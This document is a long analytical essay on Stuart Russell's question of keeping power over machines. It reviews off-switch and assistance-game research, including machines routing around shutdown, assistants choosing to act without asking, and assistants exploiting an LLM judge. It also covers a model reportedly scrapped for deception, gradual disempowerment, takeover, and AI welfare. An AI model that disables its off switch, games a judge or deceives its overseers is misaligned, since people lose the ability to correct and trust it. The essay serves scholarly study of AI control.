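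Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats it as certain that carrying on is better. If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey the switch, the human can order the safe plan and shut the machine down when it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the gain disappears if the machine can find a route around the point where the switch works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that people can verify, rather than on everything else in the machine being correct. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module, and he leaves open how to arrange that.

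Carey shows only that the conclusion no longer follows once an assumption is broken, but people want an off switch precisely for the cases where an assumption has failed. Neth raises a related problem for Russell's approach, which was attractive because nobody would have to write down human preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on his initial beliefs, somebody has to get those beliefs roughly right instead, and Neth sees no reason to expect that to be easier.

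The error can be subtler than a wrong sign. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain stage, the person can place a block on the side or on top. Only the side placement suits the shape she wants, while either placement suits the other shape. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, so it considers a side placement twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the other. When it sees a side placement, it raises its probability for the first shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* was below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, so the robot builds the wrong shape, and nothing she does with her blocks can stop it.

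Their remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose her moves partly to inform it, and so takes the side placement as a deliberate sign. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where a single action can distinguish each goal from the others, a condition that few human purposes are likely to meet.

### A machine that has finished learning

Suppose instead that nothing is wrong with Rob, and he studies Alice's past trips until he knows that the hotel is worth between +5 and +15 to her. This is the last row of the table, where asking gains him nothing. This objection is usually called the problem of "fully updated deference", after an entry on the website Arbital that Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) cite in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

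In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. They note that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. With Rob's original numbers, if he could learn the hotel's exact value from Alice's records, booking only when it is positive would be worth 18, while asking her would be worth 18 − 26*e*. He does better by not asking her if there is any chance that she decides wrongly.

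A defender of assistance games can answer that nothing has gone wrong, because if Rob knows what Alice wants, she gets the right decision every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine that had learned all of someone's preferences could still make a disastrous choice if it lacked a fact that only that person knew. This is a good reason for today's systems to ask us, but it becomes weaker as machines come to know more than we do.

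Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

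If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = +1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = +7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So in the best joint strategy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares all its goals.

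The assistant could always defer if it could tell the person everything it had seen. But a limited channel between them can make it defer less than it would with no channel, and so can giving the person more information. Garber and colleagues argue that this can be a problem even when the person's payoff rises, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. If it does, maximising it at the cost of deference is a bad trade. This is a fair point, although it also applies to the shared payoff on which assistance games rest.

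### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

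A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero, which separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. To train it, they needed a simulated human that behaved like a real one, so they based the simulation on recordings of five people building houses.

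The simulated human needed about 245 actions per house when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. The AssistanceZero assistant built about a quarter of the house, while an assistant that learned by imitating a human expert built about 3%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. After a practice build, each participant built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On average, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions they needed by a statistically significant amount. Participants liked how it responded to correction. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the others itself.

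These results show that assistance games can work at a useful scale, which many researchers had doubted, but they are weak evidence about control. The game had no off switch, and the assistant was less capable than an expert human. The goal was also a house plan, which a computer can score exactly, block by block, and almost nothing else people want can be scored that way.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models, treating chat messages as actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This setup would reward the assistant for asking questions, but the judge's verdict would become a fixed objective, and an assistant might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Russell told his audience in 2024 that he wasn't ready to say "throw away your ChatGPT" and buy an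 assistance-game solver.

### Does the new question answer the old one?

Russell's new question is about how to guarantee that we will be happy with the result, and it doesn't mention power. A machine that ran everything and gave people what they wanted would meet that guarantee. Russell expects such a machine to let us switch it off because it would be uncertain about our preferences. But we could then switch it off only because the machine calculates that letting us do so is worthwhile. We keep that ability as long as the machine has the right design, assigns some probability to our true preferences, and stays uncertain enough for our judgment to be worth the risk of our mistakes.

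That isn't power forever in the sense of the original question, so the answer to that question is still "Obviously, we can't." Russell has replaced the aim of keeping power over the machine with that of building a machine we don't need to control. If he succeeds, losing the final say would be much less dangerous. Even then, somebody has to make sure that people build only machines of this kind. Russell is "less sanguine" about that, and compares the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate.

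### Proofs, red lines and certificates

He therefore pairs the mathematics with regulation. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction and to prove it before release. In the 2024 talk he objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that a system arrives from somewhere and safety researchers then fix it, as if an alien spaceship had landed. "Safe" is too vague to prove, so he proposes red lines, which are clearly defined things a system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or telling terrorists how to make biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their system won't cross these lines. As a backup in case it does, the system would have a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch.

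Companies say they can't make high-confidence statements about their models. Russell answers that this results from the technology they chose. He imagines an aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes, then complained when the regulator objected that the birds kept eating passengers or dropping them in the sea.

To stop people who would ignore the law, Russell would have computer chips refuse to run any software that doesn't come with a proof of safety. The method, proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s and needs no central authority, because the chip checks the proof itself. The harder part is stating "never breaks into another computer" precisely enough to prove, and then proving it of a neural network whose workings nobody fully understands. Russell's alternative is to build systems from parts that people can analyse. He also suggests "formal oracles", which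 would only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof and so could not lie. They would be useful, but they couldn't do most of what people now use AI agents for.

Russell's latest statement on the subject came after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's October 7 account of the interview, he said he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean that we must build machines that know exactly what we want, which he called an unattainable goal.

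This is closer to a restatement of "guaranteed to be happy" than a retreat from it, because assistance games assume that the machine will never know our preferences perfectly. Carey's and Neth's objections still apply, because the machine's beliefs must not rule out the truth, even if its knowledge can be imperfect.

In the same interview, Russell criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development. He called instead for mandatory state certification of models before they reach the market, as with passenger aircraft, which need long trials and a safety certificate before they may fly. In 2024 he had said that if developers did their job right, "we don't have to do any testing". Certification based on trials is a weaker requirement than proof, but a government could introduce it for the systems companies are building now.

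## Whether keeping power over machines is the right aim

Russell's question assumes that we should want power over machines. Some critics think it confuses control with command. Others ask which humans would hold the power, or whether any human would be entitled to it.

### Control without command

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. In their view, control depends mainly on how well people can do what they want, whether or not they command anything else. For example, a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

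According to Chin and colleagues, anyone in control needs four things. First, they must be able to set and change goals. Second, they need a system that keeps noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. Third, that system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call "requisite variety". Fourth, the goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole. Command over AI is not one of the four, and people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts.

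Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction between a narrow control problem and a wide one. The narrow problem is how humans can stay in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem is how to make sure the system turns out to be good, as humans perceive it. Müller cites *Human Compatible* for the wide problem, although Russell's question about power clearly states the narrow one.

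A machine that ruled the world and gave everyone what they wanted would solve the wide problem but not the narrow one, because humans wouldn't be in charge.

By Chin and colleagues' definition, whether people would still be in control depends on how the machine rules. If people tell it what they want and it delivers, they are in control, because they are setting goals and using the machine to achieve them. But if it anticipates every wish, people get what they want without doing anything, and Chin and colleagues don't count that as control. For the same reason, they don't count humanity as being in control of the sunrise.

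Either ruler might step down if people asked, but only because it was willing to. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people who depend on such willingness aren't free. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. By this definition, a benevolent dictator dominates his subjects and a kind owner dominates a pet. Citizens can be free under a government because they can dispute its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence, so its good intentions wouldn't make us free. He thinks that even a machine that consulted us and carried out our wishes, as Russell proposes, would dominate us. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we have strong reason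 to stop the research that might lead to it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies by applying Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our choices, and we couldn't overthrow God either. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist, and anyone who hopes that God does exist must reject one of its premises. Some people will accept the conclusion about God, so the reply doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. The comparison also favors the machine, because Luck's God is good by nature, whereas engineers have to make a machine good and might fail. If they failed, people would badly need to be able to remove it.

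Sparrow therefore gives a good reason to keep the word "power" in Russell's question. Chin and colleagues' own conditions give another, because a machine that was far more capable than us and had different goals would be an obstacle we lacked the capacity to overcome.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that missing a train counts. They don't think anyone can avoid all such failures, and care more about whether people can recover from them. That is more realistic than asking for absolute power. It also gives "forever" a sensible meaning, which is that people should avoid any loss of control they could never reverse.

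### Keeping the authority and losing the power

People could keep full legal power over machines but lose the ability to use it. Russell calls this the problem of enfeeblement. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he illustrates it with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". The people in the story have no useful work because the Machine looks after them, so they spend their time giving and listening to lectures. Russell considers such a future a disaster, as he does nuclear war.

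Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because everything would fall apart if they didn't. Schools, grades and Nobel Prizes reward learning, but he thinks they exist mostly because learning has been necessary. Once learning is no longer necessary, the culture that supports it might decay very quickly.

Russell believes that a properly designed machine would help to prevent people from becoming helpless. People don't want that, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to help them, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. But the parents decide when the child is ready, and the child can't overrule them. A machine that withheld help for our own good would have similar authority over us, which is what Sparrow objects to. Russell could answer that people might ask for this treatment in advance, as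 someone on a diet asks a friend to hide the biscuits. The machine would then be acting on their authority, provided they could still change their minds.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if they stayed perfectly competent. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so most businesses need human workers and human customers. Similarly, a government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs citizens who work. If it could live on taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little reason to make sure citizens were represented.

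Humans can lose power to machines even if no machine seeks it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a competitor whose AI decides faster. The winners can then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop companies from handing decisions to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people might still get richer while losing their influence over the economy. If their income doubles while the economy grows tenfold, they can buy twice as much, but their share of the total falls to a fifth of what it was. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

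All this could happen even if every machine had an off-switch and obeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that conflict is missing from a scenario in which every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

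Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that the companies replacing workers would also gain political influence. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, and he is probably right that the process wouldn't be smooth, but he gives fewer reasons to expect the resistance to succeed. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so opposition should be strongest early on, before AI has replaced many people.

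Most of this fits Russell's question if "retain power" means keeping real influence and not just formal authority. But the fight would be partly among humans, between those who profit from AI and those it replaces, and that is harder to fit into his question.

### Who "we" are

The "we" in Russell's question doesn't specify which humans retain power. If a company built a machine that obeyed the company perfectly and forever, some humans would have retained power over an entity more powerful than themselves. That could count as success, even though everyone else might be at their mercy.

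In May 2026 Russell testified in a federal court in Oakland as an expert witness for Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying promises to keep the company a nonprofit. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, Russell said that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and an increasing lead over everyone else. He described the contest as a "winner take all" struggle that itself threatens humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that he also spoke of a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". A developer that slows down for safety risks losing the advantage to one that doesn't.

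Russell was at the trial to describe these pressures in general, not to assess OpenAI's documents or safety policies. The first company's growing lead is also a prediction. But the trial illustrated the problem with "we" in Russell's question. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said they had wanted AGI to benefit humanity and not to be under any one person's control. Each side accused the other of seeking that control. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge.

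Russell wants machines to serve everybody's preferences. In *Human Compatible* he argues that loyalty to one owner isn't enough, since a loyal robot might delay an official's plane so that its owner can keep a dinner date. But a robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight might leave its owner to make her own dinner because people in South Sudan need its help more, and few customers would buy one.

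A machine that serves many people also has to weigh their preferences against each other. Suppose one plan is worth 8 to Ann and nothing to Ben, while another is worth 4 to Ann and 5 to Ben. If both people count equally, the machine chooses the plan that helps them both, by 9 to 8. If Ann counts more than 1.25 times as much as Ben, it chooses the plan that helps only her. The machine is equally obedient in both cases, so whoever sets the weights has much of the power that Russell's question is about.

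In his 2024 talk, Russell said that games with many humans and many machines still needed work. He expected that machines all trying to solve an assistance game would cooperate to help the humans, but he hadn't yet formulated this precisely or proved it. Even if he is right, the result might not cover machines that work for rival companies or governments and have different sets of people to help.

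It is also unclear whether humanity can hold power the way a company can. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from what billions of people do. They find that international institutions come closest to setting goals deliberately, as with the United Nations' development goals.

A defender of Russell's question can reply that there is no power to share unless somebody can control the machines. That is true, but it isn't a good reason to postpone sharing it, because a company that had solved the control problem alone, and had the lead Russell describes, might see no need to share.

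### Machines with moral standing

If some machines could suffer, or had lives that mattered to them, keeping power over them forever would look much like slavery. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that in general nobody should design AI persons to be safe and aligned. He calls an AI system a person if its moral standing is similar to a human's, safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals.

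Schwitzgebel argues that persons who appreciate their own worth will sometimes put their interests ahead of other people's, and will rebel if others oppress them badly enough. A designer who makes sure that a person never does either, he argues, has built someone without enough self-respect. His example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants nothing except to serve the girl who owns her. Klara is content, but Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity because her makers produced a slave who couldn't desire freedom.

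To show that self-respect matters, he imagines that you see a train full of passengers in a mirror. You think they all deserve respect, and then you recognise one of them as yourself. It would be strange to decide that this passenger alone doesn't deserve it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends AI servants, compares them to a person who likes washing dishes and takes a job doing it. Schwitzgebel answers that the human dishwasher had, or should have had, a chance to explore other values in childhood, and keeps the job because it serves their own interests. He admits he probably can't persuade classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure.

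Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that making a person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for the person to live freely. If he is right, we shouldn't create digital persons at all.

Russell has more doubts about keeping power over machines than his question suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that, from their own point of view, humans have to retain control. But if machines had subjective experience and control meant "inflicting unlimited suffering on sentient beings", he thought people might be unable to proceed with AI at all. He said the situation would be "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to "be our slaves forever". When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested making machines that enjoyed satisfying human preferences, Russell said that even this didn't seem right, and that we wouldn't want to drug human beings so that they were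 happy to be our servants.

Russell wants people to keep power over machines only if doing so doesn't wrong the machines. Nobody knows how to tell whether it does. Schwitzgebel thinks it is optimistic to expect that we will work out within a century what gives a being moral standing and whether an AI system has it. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, cites estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2050.

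In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that there is. Safety researchers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter them and shut them down. Doing these things to a human would raise serious moral questions. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that promote both safety and welfare, and preparing for cases where people have to choose between the two.

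Giving up control might not help the machines, though. A commenter on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* says the researcher Carl Shulman thinks an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A machine ruthless enough to seize power from humans wouldn't necessarily treat other machines well.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that giving machines rights could make humans safer. If people can switch off an AI system whenever they like, and its goals conflict with ours, it has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can, so that both sides could gain more from years of trade than from a fight. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. But trade protects people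 only while they have something the machines want, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could run out of things to offer. Property rights for machines might speed that up.

Power over persons isn't always wrong. Parents have power over their children only until the children grow up, and citizens of a democracy have a share in their government's power. Permanent power over persons who have no say is hard to justify. Sparrow's objection to a kind machine ruler applies equally to a kind human one, and he notes a "profound tension between AI's freedom and our own". As long as nobody can tell whether machines are persons, there is a good case for keeping control of them, because people could lose everything through a mistake. Keeping control forever would need a further argument.

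Some people conclude that machines should replace us. Chin and colleagues, who call them "AI successionists", write that such ideas have gained momentum in recent years. Some successionists oppose any human suffering but would accept a future in which digital species replace us. Russell mentioned the view in his 2024 talk and said, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that." A successionist could object that such a vote would include only humans.

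Even if machines had moral standing, it wouldn't follow that they should replace us. If a machine mattered as much as a person, we would have reason to treat it well, but not to get rid of people for its sake. Successionists need to show that machines' lives would be worth more than ours, and that this would entitle machines to our place. Few people would accept that reasoning from another group of humans who claimed their lives were worth more.
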